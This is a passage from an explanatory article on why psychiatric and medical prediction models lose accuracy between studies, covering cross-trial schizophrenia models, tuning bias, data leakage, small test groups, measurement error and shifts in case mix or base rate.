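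A bigger difficulty for this explanation is that the original models scored 0.60 in cross-validation. Each used the same 217 predictors with only 99 to 481 patients from a single trial, so an excess of predictors should have hurt their accuracy more than that of the pooled models. With 320 patients and the same $\Delta$, the formula above gives 0.53. Either the 0.60 was too high because Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings using the same cross-validation that produced the score, or each trial contained predictive information that held only within that trial. The 2018 version of the study favours the first explanation, because its models did about as poorly on a held-back half of their own trial as on other trials.

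### A model built on 18 trials

Hieronymus and colleagues then built a better model from the 33 predictors by combining five algorithms: the elastic net, logistic regression, a random forest and two other methods built from decision trees. When trained on 384 patients, it averaged 0.60 on other patients from the 18 trials. Training it on 4,384 patients, more than eleven times as many, raised the average by only three percentage points, to 0.63. The elastic net, the main method of the original study, was the weakest of the five algorithms at 0.58 to 0.59.

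They then left out each of the 18 trials in turn and tested whether an unseen trial was harder to predict than a random sample of the same size. For 16 of the 18 trials, the score fell within the 95% range for random samples. Even if the trials did not differ, at least two of the 18 would fall outside that range about 23% of the time. This is the best evidence that differences between trials were a minor problem, at least for trials of two closely related drugs from one company. However, the ranges are wide for small trials, so a moderate loss of accuracy in any one of them could go unnoticed.

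The most favourable result came from three trials, none with a placebo group, that the team had not used in any earlier step. The model's balanced accuracy on their 1,508 patients was 0.68, higher than on the 18 trials that supplied its training data. If its sensitivity and specificity were equal, 57% of the patients it predicted to be in remission actually were, compared with 39% of all patients.

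The comparison with the earlier 0.63 is imperfect because the three unseen trials differed from the other 18. None of the three had a placebo group, and 13% of their patients had no final rating, compared with 31% in the others. Hieronymus and colleagues say the three trials are not an ideal test because one of them supplied 71% of the patients. They also consider scores of 0.63 to 0.68 far too low for clinical use.

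The team also tuned the model's settings on all 18 trials at once, because the archive's remote computers were too slow to repeat the tuning for every test. The tests on those 18 trials therefore used patients who had already influenced the settings. This can raise the scores a little, including in the leave-one-trial-out test, but it can't explain the 0.68, because the team tuned nothing on the three unseen trials.

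A more serious worry is that a model can do better than chance without predicting who responds to treatment. Patients who start just above the remission cut-off need only a small improvement to cross it, so a model with all 30 ratings can rank patients by their distance from the cut-off. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of their model's accuracy comes from this.

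### Two cohorts in which remission carried over

*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, a study led by Fiona Coutts of King's College London, tested this concern with two large trials that differed much more than the five Janssen trials did. One enrolled Americans with established schizophrenia. The 594 who supplied training data were 41 years old on average, and 30.5% were in remission after three months. The other trial enrolled 323 Europeans in a first episode of psychosis, with an average age of 26 and a remission rate of 67.8%.

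The team fitted models using 91 predictors that both trials had recorded. They tested each model by cross-validation and then on patients from the other trial, for four definitions of a good outcome at three months.

| Outcome at three months | Established patients, cross-validation | Same model, first-episode patients | First-episode patients, cross-validation | Same model, established patients |
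|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission (balanced accuracy) | 69.0% | 63.5% | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| PANSS total (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Percentage change in PANSS (correlation) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| PANSS down by at least 25% | weak | failed | weak | failed |

Predictions of remission carried over between continents and stages of illness. Percentage change was almost unpredictable everywhere, since correlations of 0.23 and 0.14 account for about 5% and 2% of the differences between patients. The PANSS total and remission both describe how ill a patient is at three months, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start. Percentage change largely removes the effect of that starting point. So the models could predict who would be fairly well at three months, but could barely predict who would improve.

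Coutts and colleagues checked how much of the remission model's accuracy came from starting severity. They divided each cohort into four groups by PANSS total at the start and measured accuracy within each group. Among established patients, accuracy was 60% and 62% in the two middle groups and between 50% and 57% in the least and most ill groups. They argue that a model relying on severity alone would be most accurate at the extremes, where the outcome is easy to guess.

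Comparing patients of similar severity removes most of the information that severity provides. The model averaged 57% across the four severity groups, compared with 69% for the whole cohort, which suggests that severity supplied more than half of its advantage over chance. The true share may be smaller, because a model scores 50% in any group where it gives everyone the same prediction. In the first-episode cohort, the model averaged 62% across the four groups, the same as for the whole cohort, so that model must have used something besides severity.

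Having too many predictors doesn't seem to fully explain the failures. Coutts and colleagues fitted 91 predictors to 323 first-episode patients, fewer than four patients per predictor, and the model still reached 65.7% on the other cohort. Chekroud and colleagues' pooled models had more patients per predictor, between 4.8 and 6.5, but averaged 54%.

The predictors may explain part of the gap. A timed test in which patients match symbols to digits was among the important predictors in both remission models, and unemployment was one in the first-episode model. Chekroud and colleagues list no cognitive tests among their predictors and say their data lacked information on social circumstances. The outcome may matter too, since a patient's condition three months after starting treatment could be easier to predict than their condition on one day in the fourth week after a crisis.

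Differences in the drugs used between trials may also matter, as Chekroud and colleagues suspected. The first-episode model was 75.0% accurate for patients on haloperidol and 53.5% accurate for those on quetiapine. But each group had only about 65 patients, so chance could easily account for much of the difference.

### Why five trials cannot settle the question

Balanced accuracy averages two shares, and in a small trial one of those shares depends on very few people. If $n_1$ patients reach remission and $n_0$ do not, the 95% margin of error is about

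$$1.96 \times \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{n_1} + \frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{n_0}}$$

For the older adults, with 24 patients in remission and 75 not, this gives 0.11 in either direction, the same spread as for coin tosses. Classifying one remitter differently changes the balanced accuracy by two percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 0.54 would usually score between 0.43 and 0.65 in this trial. That range includes chance, every score in the random-number experiment's table, and the best score in any of the original cross-trial tests.

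The margin of error for the average over all five trials is about 0.03, not counting the effect of which patients the model happened to be fitted to. The elastic net's 0.54 is therefore only just distinguishable from the 0.58 that Hieronymus and colleagues got with fewer predictors. In their own comparison, all five original elastic net scores fell within both the range expected with the random numbers and the range expected without them. The evidence is clearer for the random forests, since two of the five original scores fell below the range expected for 33 predictors alone.

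Measuring a balanced accuracy to within 0.02 would take about 2,600 patients in the left-out trial, if about 35% of them reached remission. The largest trial that either team used had 1,070 patients with ratings.

Random choices in the software also add noise to the scores for single trials. Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, reran the published random forest code of Chekroud and colleagues and changed only the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The overall scores moved by no more than 0.002. Some scores for single trials moved much more, especially the training scores for the larger chronic trial and for the older adults. Vos and colleagues present this as a failure to reproduce the study. It is better read as support for the study's averages, which barely changed, and as a warning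 against reading much into any one trial's score.

Nobody in this dispute has reported an experiment that tests both explanations together. Researchers would need to fit models with few predictors and with many, then test each model on held-back patients from the same trials and on a left-out trial. Chekroud and colleagues never tried a small set of predictors. Hieronymus and colleagues compared small and large sets only on random samples, and tested only the small set on left-out trials.

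### Unreliable measurement

Even a perfect modelling procedure can't predict beyond what the measurements allow. Karvelis and colleagues give a formula, published by Charles Spearman in 1904, for how measurement error weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{ICC}_x \cdot \text{ICC}_y}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures reliability. It is 1 if repeated measurements of the same patients agree perfectly and 0 if the differences between patients' scores are all error. $\text{ICC}_x$ is the reliability of the predictor and $\text{ICC}_y$ is the reliability of the outcome.

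One example is the response to antidepressants. Models that use brain and cognitive measurements explain about 20% of the variation in improvement, a correlation of 0.45. The usual depression scale is reliable, with an ICC of 0.94, but brain signals recorded during a task have an average ICC of only 0.4. In the formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.4 × 0.94, or 0.61, so the true correlation would be 0.73. Karvelis and colleagues calculate that perfect measurement would raise the AUC from 0.73 to 0.87.

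For a yes-or-no outcome such as remission, they use a related formula for the distance $d$ between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{ICC}_1\,\text{ICC}_2}{\text{ICC}_1+\text{ICC}_2}\,\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\kappa\right)}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\text{ICC}_1$ and $\text{ICC}_2$ are the predictor's reliability in each group, and $\kappa$ measures how much two raters agree, beyond chance, on who belongs in which group. A model that would have an AUC of 0.75 with perfect measurement has an AUC of 0.71 if the predictor's reliability is 0.8 in both groups and $\kappa$ is 0.6.

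Remission is vulnerable to this kind of error because it depends on a cut-off for each of eight symptoms. Scoring one of them 4 instead of 3 turns a remission into a non-remission. Newer instruments are also gradually replacing the scale for negative symptoms such as social withdrawal. The diagnosis is uncertain too. Karvelis and colleagues report a $\kappa$ of 0.46 for schizophrenia and related psychotic disorders.

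Measurement error lowers accuracy in tests both within and between trials, so it helps explain why the models never got far above 0.60. It could explain the further fall to 0.54 only if raters were less consistent in some trials than in others.

### Predicting the outcome or the benefit

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what difference the drug will make, but the models mostly predicted who would be well at week 4 with or without it.

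In the 18 trials, 36.4% of patients on the drugs and 31.1% on placebo were in remission. This difference is probably smaller than the drugs' real effect, because more patients left the placebo groups early (39%, against 28% in the drug groups). If everyone who left counts as not in remission, the shares are 26% on the drugs and 19% on placebo. Unless the drugs also prevent some remissions, about 7 of every 100 patients treated reach remission because of the drug, and 19 would have reached it anyway. A model could correctly predict all 26 remissions without being able to tell which 7 the drug caused.

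To identify the 7, a model would have to predict two outcomes for each person, one with the drug and one without, and nobody observes both. Researchers can only compare similar patients who received different treatments. Chekroud and colleagues included interaction terms to do this, but the five trials had only 262 placebo patients, far too few for the purpose. With remission rates like those above, the margin of error for the average difference between drug and placebo is about six percentage points, larger than the 5.3-point difference itself. The margin is about 12 points when comparing the drug's benefit between two halves of the patients.

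Another possible reason is that patients differ little in how much they benefit from a drug. Lorenzo Guizzaro, a statistician who has worked at the European Medicines Agency, gives his personal view in a set of slides, *Precision psychiatry*. He warns against concluding from a percentage of "responders" that some patients respond and others do not. If a drug lowered every patient's PANSS total by exactly eight points more than a placebo would, some patients would cross the cut-off for response and others would fall short, so the trial would report responders and non-responders although everyone had benefited equally. No predictor could then identify who benefits more, however many patients researchers recruited.

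If benefit does vary, only a small share of patients gain from the drug, which makes them hard to find. Karvelis and colleagues estimate that about 15% of patients respond to antidepressants beyond placebo. At that rate and the cut-off they consider reasonable, their example model would miss 46% of the patients who would benefit, and 71% of those it selected for treatment would not benefit.

Predicting the outcome can still be useful when doctors have a different treatment to offer. Coutts and colleagues are thinking of clozapine, an antipsychotic that works for some patients whom other drugs have failed. Because of its severe side effects, guidelines recommend it only after two other antipsychotics have failed, and in practice patients often wait years. A model that identified likely non-remitters could shorten the wait, but they judge their models not ready for this. The model fitted to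 established patients overestimated the risk of non-remission in the first-episode cohort, where remission was more than twice as common. Doctors who trusted its probabilities would have considered clozapine for young patients who were going to recover without it.

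## How can a test score be too high within a single study?

The schizophrenia models were weak even on held-back patients from their own trial. Many other published models reach accuracies above 95% at that stage, but some of those scores are wrong before anyone tries the model in a second study. Cross-validation gives a fair estimate only if the held-back patients had no influence on the model and the researchers would have reported the score whatever it was. Routine data preparation can violate the first condition without anyone noticing, and trying several analyses and publishing the best one violates the second.

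### Choosing predictors before splitting the data

A standard textbook example simulates 50 patients, 25 ill and 25 healthy, and gives each of them 5,000 random numbers as predictors. Because the predictors are random, any model's true error rate on new patients is 50%. A researcher selects the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with illness across all 50 patients, and only then cross-validates a model that uses those 100. The model is a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient in the training data. Over 50 repetitions of this experiment, the average cross-validated error was 3%.

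With 50 patients, a random predictor's correlation with illness typically differs from zero by about 0.14. The strongest 100 of 5,000 random predictors, the top 2%, have correlations above roughly 0.33 or below −0.33 by chance. Because they are chosen using all 50 patients, these chance correlations also appear in the patients later held back for cross-validation. In held-back groups of ten, the chosen predictors had an average correlation of about 0.28 with illness, although they would average zero in the next 50 patients.

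If the researcher instead chooses the 100 predictors again in every round, using only the 40 patients not held back, the error returns to about 50%. Dropping predictors that barely vary between patients is safe even before any patients are held back, because this step does not use the outcome.

In real data the inflation is smaller, because the predictors contain some information. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two datasets on which other teams had reported nearly perfect cancer classifiers. One had 2,000 genes measured in 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, and the other had 7,129 genes measured in 72 samples of two kinds of leukaemia. When they chose three genes using all the samples, the cross-validated error was 6.5% for colon and zero for leukaemia. When they chose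 the genes again in each round of cross-validation, the error was about 15% for colon, with eight or more genes, and about 5% for leukaemia. Tumours differ a good deal from normal tissue, so even the corrected classifiers worked. The bias does the most damage when the predictors contain little information about the outcome, as is usual in psychiatry.

Studies have continued to choose predictors on the whole sample despite the warning against it. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*, a review of the field, identifies at least three studies that did so and several more whose descriptions are unclear on this point. The highest accuracies in the review often come from studies that selected predictors. Chekroud and colleagues avoided this mistake because they chose their 217 predictors by availability, not by any link with remission.

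### Tuning on the patients who supply the score

Chekroud and colleagues were less strict about the elastic net's settings, because they used the same folds to pick the best of 400 combinations and to compute the reported score. A combination's cross-validated score is its real accuracy plus some luck, so picking the highest score favours combinations with good luck.

How much tuning inflates the score depends on how different the 400 combinations are. If the predictors contained no information, a model's balanced accuracy in trials of these sizes would typically be 0.03 or 0.04 above or below 0.50. The best of 400 independent attempts would then average about 0.60, which is the score the team reported. But the combinations are far from independent, because neighbouring values of $\lambda$ produce nearly identical weights. If they were equivalent to five independent attempts, the best would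 average 0.54. The team also selected by AUC and reported balanced accuracy, which weakens the effect a little. Tuning therefore probably explains some of the models' advantage over chance within their own trials, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Cross-validation can underestimate error more for flexible methods than for simple ones. In textbook simulations that used cross-validation to choose the size of a simple model, the cross-validated error was within 4% of the true error. For decision trees, it can be about 10% too low, so a true error of 30% looks like 27%.

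Nested cross-validation removes the problem by putting one cross-validation inside another. With ten groups at each level, it works like this:

1. Divide the patients into ten outer groups and set one aside.
2. Within the other nine, run a complete ten-fold cross-validation for each of the 400 combinations.
3. Keep the best combination and use it to fit a model to all nine groups.
4. Score that model on the outer group set aside in step 1.
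5. Repeat with each of the other outer groups and average the ten scores.

The patients in step 4 have no influence on the settings. The ten rounds may end with ten different combinations, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including the tuning. Nesting takes more computing time. Chekroud and colleagues fitted 40,000 models per trial, and nesting would have raised that to 400,000. That much computation is practical for a regression on a few hundred patients but not for a large neural network, for which a single untouched test group serves the same purpose. The tests on other trials did not need nesting, because those trials' patients were not used in the tuning.

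### Trying many variants and reporting the best

Nested cross-validation covers only the choices that researchers automate. They also decide by hand which patients to exclude, how to define a good outcome, how to fill in missing values, and which algorithm to use. If they check the test score after each change and keep the best version, they are tuning on the test patients too, and usually nobody counts the attempts.

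Suppose a worthless model makes predictions for 100 test patients, half of them ill. On average it gets 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. About one attempt in 35 gets 60 or more right. Over 20 independent attempts, there is a 44% chance that at least one gets 60 or more right, and the best of the 20 gets 59 right on average. The same calculation gives the following averages for the best attempt with other numbers of patients and attempts.

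| Test patients | 1 attempt | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| 100 | 50% | 56% | 59% | 63% |
| 500 | 50% | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 52% | 53% | 54% |

The inflation depends more on the number of patients than on the number of attempts. Going from 20 attempts to 100 adds four or five points in the two smallest groups, while having ten times as many patients cuts the inflation by about two thirds. Real variants of an analysis share patients and most of their predictors, so 20 of them produce less inflation than 20 independent attempts.

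Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the effect on real brain scans of one person who looked at pictures of faces and places over 12 sessions. Varoquaux swapped the labels "face" and "place" in every second session, so that no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard analyses, which differed in the algorithm, the number of brain locations and the amount of image smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores lay between 44% and 52%. The best score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. The 71% is higher than the table would suggest because measurements from the same session resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

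*Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, part of a 2023 debate in *Nature* about linking brain scans to behaviour, describes a competition to find biomarkers. The longer researchers spent with the data, the better their cross-validated scores became, but the models with the best of these scores did worse on data held back from the competitors.

Researchers can guard against this by fixing the analysis in advance. *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* compares repeated cross-validation to p-hacking (rerunning an analysis until it gives a significant result) and suggests registering the cross-validation procedure beforehand. Chekroud and colleagues registered theirs before they had the data.

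### Small test groups and selective publication

A score can also be too high when a team makes no mistake and runs only one analysis. With 100 patients and a true accuracy of 75%, the observed accuracy falls within seven points of the true one in 90% of studies and further off in the rest, through luck alone. Varoquaux found that this is the best case. In real brain-imaging data, cross-validated scores differed from the model's accuracy on a large independent test group by ten points or more about one time in ten, and half of these errors were overestimates.

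Test scores were noisy in a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. Entrants trained their models on 86 people, and the organisers scored each entry on one group of 30 people and another of 28. The same entry's two scores often differed by around 15 points. Such small groups are normal in the field. Across 642 brain-imaging studies, the median sample was 89.

Random errors raise test scores about as often as they lower them, so they would do little harm if journals published everything, but journals tend to publish successes. Suppose many teams each test a model with a true accuracy of 55% on 100 patients, and journals publish only results significantly better than chance, which requires at least 59 correct predictions. About a quarter of the teams succeed, and their average published accuracy is 61%, so they report more than twice the model's real advantage over chance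 even though nobody has done anything wrong. If every team had 1,000 patients, more than 90% would succeed and the published average would be 55%.

Selective publication should therefore make reported accuracy fall as studies get larger. Varoquaux combined the studies from several reviews and found this decline in most of the reviews. Depression was an exception, but none of the depression studies was large. The *Nature* reply describes the same decline in studies that predict behaviour from brain scans, where published correlations run from 0.25 to 0.9 and look more like scores on training data than scores on new people.

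The pattern may also arise because large studies often recruit at many sites and use different scanners, so their patients vary more and may be harder to predict. Varoquaux notes that very few studies have compared small uniform groups with large mixed ones using the same analysis, and that in an autism study that did, pooling the sites improved prediction. Both explanations probably contribute. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020), in *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction*, advise against any prediction analysis with fewer than several hundred observations. Two of the five schizophrenia trials fall short of that, the one in older adults (99 participants) and the one in teenagers (182).

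### One patient on both sides of the split

The largest documented errors come from studies with many measurements per patient. For example, an eye scan by optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image tissue in depth, is a stack of cross-sections. Neighbouring cross-sections look almost the same, even in their noise. If researchers split the images at random into training and test sets, the training set will often contain an image nearly identical to a given test image.

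Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained the same neural network on public datasets split in different ways. One split allowed images from the same patient in both the training and test sets, while the other kept all images from a patient, or from one complete scan, in the same set. They trained 50 models for each split.

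| Dataset | Classes | Split by image | Split by patient or scan | Split supplied with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, 45 people | 2 | 97.8% | 93.5% | none |
| Retina, 45 people | 3 | 89.9% | 60.3% | none |
| Retina, large collection, version 2 | 4 | 77.0% | 66.9% | 91.1% |
| Retina, large collection, version 3 | 4 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

The second row shows a loss of 30 points. The breast images lost only four, presumably because cancerous and healthy tissue are easy to tell apart and a correctly tested model already scored close to the maximum. The 91.1% in the third row has a different cause, the ready-made test set supplied with the large collection. Researchers have downloaded that collection more than 14,500 times. In version 2, its test set overlapped with the training data by 92%. Teams that used the set as supplied had the same overlap in their tests, and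 several published accuracies above 95%.

A test score can also be too high when pieces of one person's recording are in both the training and test data. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They had five minutes of recording from each of 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment, and cut each recording into about 150 two-second pieces. When they split the pieces at random into ten groups, around 135 of a person's pieces were in the training data and 15 in the test data. A network could then score well by matching a test piece to a person whose diagnosis was already in the training data, and its accuracy was 99.8%. When they kept each person's pieces together, the same network's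 accuracy was 53.0%, with a confidence interval from 43.1% to 64.8% that includes chance.

In a repeat of the test for epileptic seizures, using recordings from 14 patients, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. The drop is smaller because every patient contributed pieces with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient does not reveal whether a piece contains one. *More slices, less truth* gives direct evidence of what such networks use in heart scans. The image regions that contributed most to its networks' worst errors were always structures around the heart rather than the heart itself.

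Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 published EEG studies, and only 17 clearly kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, not both. Another 39 split the data by recording segment or did not mention patients when they described the split, three split both by patient and by segment, and four were unclear. Some of the 39 may have split by patient without saying so. Microscopy has a similar problem. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) list studies with near-perfect accuracy on thousands of images from only tens of specimens, and they propose a test that shuffles the specimens' labels.

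For Alzheimer's disease, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, sorted 44 studies by their risk of leakage. The 27 studies that confirmed they split their data by patient reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, while the high-risk studies reported 95% to 99%. The groups used different data and methods, so the gap only suggests that leakage raised the scores. Better evidence comes from a single study that tested its model with and without a split by patient. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when it split the data by patient. Young and colleagues also report that the share of studies using high-risk methods fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to under 10% in 2022–2023, but the earlier period includes only three studies.

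### Making synthetic cases too early

Algorithms often do badly when one outcome is rare, so researchers balance the data by copying real cases of that outcome or creating artificial ones from two similar cases. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, data from the same patient can end up in both, which can make the test score too high. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists this among the errors of data preparation.

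A calculation shows how much copying cases before cross-validation can inflate a test score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the outcome and all the predictors are random numbers. Each of the 50 cases is copied until it has 19 records, which makes 950 case records. The nearest-neighbour rule is then tested by ten-fold cross-validation on all 1,900 records.

If the researcher copies cases before splitting the data, practically every case in the test group has an exact copy in the training data, so the nearest-neighbour rule has a sensitivity of 100%. A test patient without the outcome has a nearest neighbour that is, in effect, chosen at random from about 855 non-cases and 50 distinct cases. That neighbour is a case 5.5% of the time, so specificity is 94.5%. Balanced accuracy is therefore 97%, although the data contain nothing that predicts the outcome. If the researcher splits the data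 first and copies cases only within the training data, balanced accuracy returns to 50%.

The nearest-neighbour rule gains the most from the copies because it stores its training data. A regression with few weights gains much less, and blended cases leak less information than exact copies. Copying cases before the split also makes half of the test records cases, so any positive predictive value computed from them applies to a clinic where half of the patients have the outcome.

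### How common is leakage?

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a false link between the predictors and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They sort it into eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | Scoring a model on its training patients |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling in missing values, or adding synthetic cases, before the split |
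| Choosing predictors on all the data | Picking the best genes from all tissue samples |
| Duplicates | The same image in the training and test data |
| Predictors that give away the outcome | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Test data older than the training data | Predicting last year's outcomes with a model fitted to this year's |
| Related training and test data | Several scans from one patient on both sides |
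| Unrepresentative test data | Leaving out the borderline cases in a test for autism |

Predictors that give away the outcome can make a test score too high even when the data are split perfectly. *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* gives two examples from published models: an antibiotic prescription used to predict sepsis, and a hospital chaplain's blessing used to predict death. Both predictors show that someone at the bedside already expected the outcome.

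The last type in the table, testing only on clear-cut cases, is leakage only in a broad sense. In the narrower sense, leakage means that information from the test data or the outcome reached the model, and this type does not involve that. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates the score.

By 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had found 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that together identified 294 papers with leakage. Their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. Most of the fields are medical. In their AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they write that they suspect this is because medical researchers check each other's work more, and they call the total a vast underestimate.

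The total does not show how common leakage is, because it combines reviews that looked for different errors and chose their papers differently. The shares within single reviews are more useful, and they vary widely in medicine and neuroscience. One review found leakage in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers (15%), another in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatric papers (53%), and a third in 21 of 24 medical papers (88%). Most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, so they will have missed some errors.

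### What authors can rule out and readers can spot

| Cause of a high score | Can careful authors rule it out? | Can readers spot it in the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors chosen before the split | Yes, by choosing them again in every round | Only if the paper gives the order of the steps |
| Tuning on the test patients | Yes, with nested cross-validation or an untouched test group | Often, if the paper mentions neither |
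| Many variants | Partly, by registering one analysis | Rarely, unless there is a registered plan to compare |
| Small test group | No, but they can report the margin of error | Yes, from the numbers with and without the outcome |
| Selective publication | No | Not from a single paper |
| One patient on both sides | Yes, by splitting by patient | Sometimes; many more images than patients is a warning sign |
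| Synthetic cases made before the split | Yes, by splitting first | Sometimes, from the order of steps or a test group that is half cases |
| Predictors that give away the outcome | Mostly, with clinical knowledge | Often, from the list of predictors |

Errors that careful authors can easily avoid are often hard for readers to see, because they consist of a line of code in the wrong place. In a field outside medicine, the prediction of civil wars, Kapoor and Narayanan reran 12 papers that shared their complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. After correction, the advantage essentially disappeared. In one paper, the complex model's lead in AUC dropped from 0.14 to 0.01. All four had appeared in leading political science journals, and according to Princeton University's list, nobody could have caught the errors by reading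 the papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in an information sheet with 21 questions. Authors would have to argue that the training and test data never mixed, that every predictor is legitimate, and that the test patients represent the people their claims are about. The sheet would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers. Readers still can't verify the answers without the code and the data, which hospitals and drug companies often cannot release.

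Even researchers who look for leakage can underestimate it. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a 2026 comparison of models that classify brain tumours on MRI scans, first estimated that leaked images had raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because its search for duplicates was incomplete. After a fuller search, the researchers retrained the models on the same images, this time never splitting copies of an image or images from the same patient between the training and test data. They found that leakage had raised the original accuracies by three to eight percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed for the 750 images that had no copy, and no other image from the same patient, in the training data.

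## What changes from one study to the next?

Even if a team avoids all these errors and reports an unbiased score, its model can still do worse in another study because that study's patients come from a different distribution.

If $x$ stands for a patient's predictors and $y$ for the outcome, there are two ways to write their joint distribution:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

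Two studies can differ in any of four distributions. $P(x)$ is how common each kind of patient is, and $P(y)$ is the base rate of the outcome. $P(y \mid x)$, which a prediction model estimates, is the chance of the outcome for a patient with given predictors. $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of predictors among patients with the outcome and among those without it. How much a model's performance suffers depends on which of these differ.

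| What changes | In symbols | Effect on ranking (AUC) | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | $P(x)$ changes, $P(y \mid x)$ stays | AUC can rise or fall | None, if the model's probabilities were right for every kind of patient |
| Base rate | $P(y)$ changes, $P(x \mid y)$ stays | None | Probabilities become too high or too low |
| Measurement | The recorded $x$ or $y$ relates differently to the true one | None if every score shifts equally, otherwise usually a fall | Usually harmed |
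| Link between predictors and outcome | $P(y \mid x)$ changes | Small if all patients' risks move together, otherwise usually a fall | Harmed |

### A different mix of patients

Suppose a model gives every patient exactly the right probability of the outcome. In one study, half the patients have a risk of 20% and half a risk of 80%, and the model's AUC is 0.80. A second study has narrower entry rules, so half its patients have a risk of 40% and half a risk of 60%. The base rate is 50% in both studies and every predicted probability is still correct, but the AUC is now 0.60. It is lower because the patients in the second study are more alike in risk, so chance plays a larger part in which of them have the outcome.

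van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that the direction of cause and effect determines which kind of shift to expect. A prognostic model usually works from causes to effects, for example from age and cholesterol to a later heart attack. Clinics differ in how many old patients they see, so $P(x)$ changes, and the AUC should vary while calibration holds. A diagnostic model usually works backwards, from symptoms to the disease that caused them. Clinics differ in how common the disease is, so $P(y)$ changes, and calibration should vary while the AUC holds.

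To test this, van Amsterdam used 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models and calculated the relative change in each model's AUC advantage over chance. The variance of these changes was about eight times larger for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the review had no calibration figures to test the other half of the theory. Real models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors.

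Under this theory, a lower AUC for a prognostic model in a new hospital may mean only that the patients there are harder to tell apart. If the AUC and calibration both stay the same, the two settings were probably too similar to be much of a test. The theory predicts stable calibration only for kinds of patients that were in the training data, so it doesn't apply when a model fitted to adults is used on 15-year-olds.

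### A different base rate and a badly placed cut-off

Base rates differed widely between the schizophrenia trials. In the trial mislabelled "first episode", the PANSS total fell by at least 25% in 82.2% of the adults, compared with 25.8% of patients in the trial of teenagers.

Imagine a model fitted to those adults with an AUC of 0.70 in both trials. Its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for responders and one for non-responders, and the curves are the same in both trials, so only the base rate differs. Because most of the adults responded, the model gives nearly everyone a probability above 50%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the results would be:

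| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Patients who responded | 82% | 26% |
| Average predicted probability | 82% | 78% |
| Predicted to respond | 316 of 321 | 176 of 182 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 29% |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 99% |
| Specificity | 4% | 4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The model ranks the teenagers as well as it ranked the adults, but its predicted probabilities are far too high for them. A teenager with a predicted probability of 93% has an even chance of responding. The model therefore classifies almost every teenager as a responder, and its balanced accuracy is close to chance.

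But balanced accuracy is just as poor among the adults, because a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity. A badly placed cut-off can therefore explain a low score in every trial, but not a fall between trials unless something else has changed too. If the researcher moved the cut-off to 0.82, the adults' base rate, balanced accuracy would be 0.64 in both trials.

Chekroud and colleagues do not give a cut-off in their article. They fitted their models with caret, a software package that uses 0.5 by default for yes-or-no outcomes. Hieronymus and colleagues used the same package with that default and noted that a better cut-off might have raised their scores. For their tests on other trials, Chekroud and colleagues report only balanced accuracy in the article and leave other measures to the supplement.

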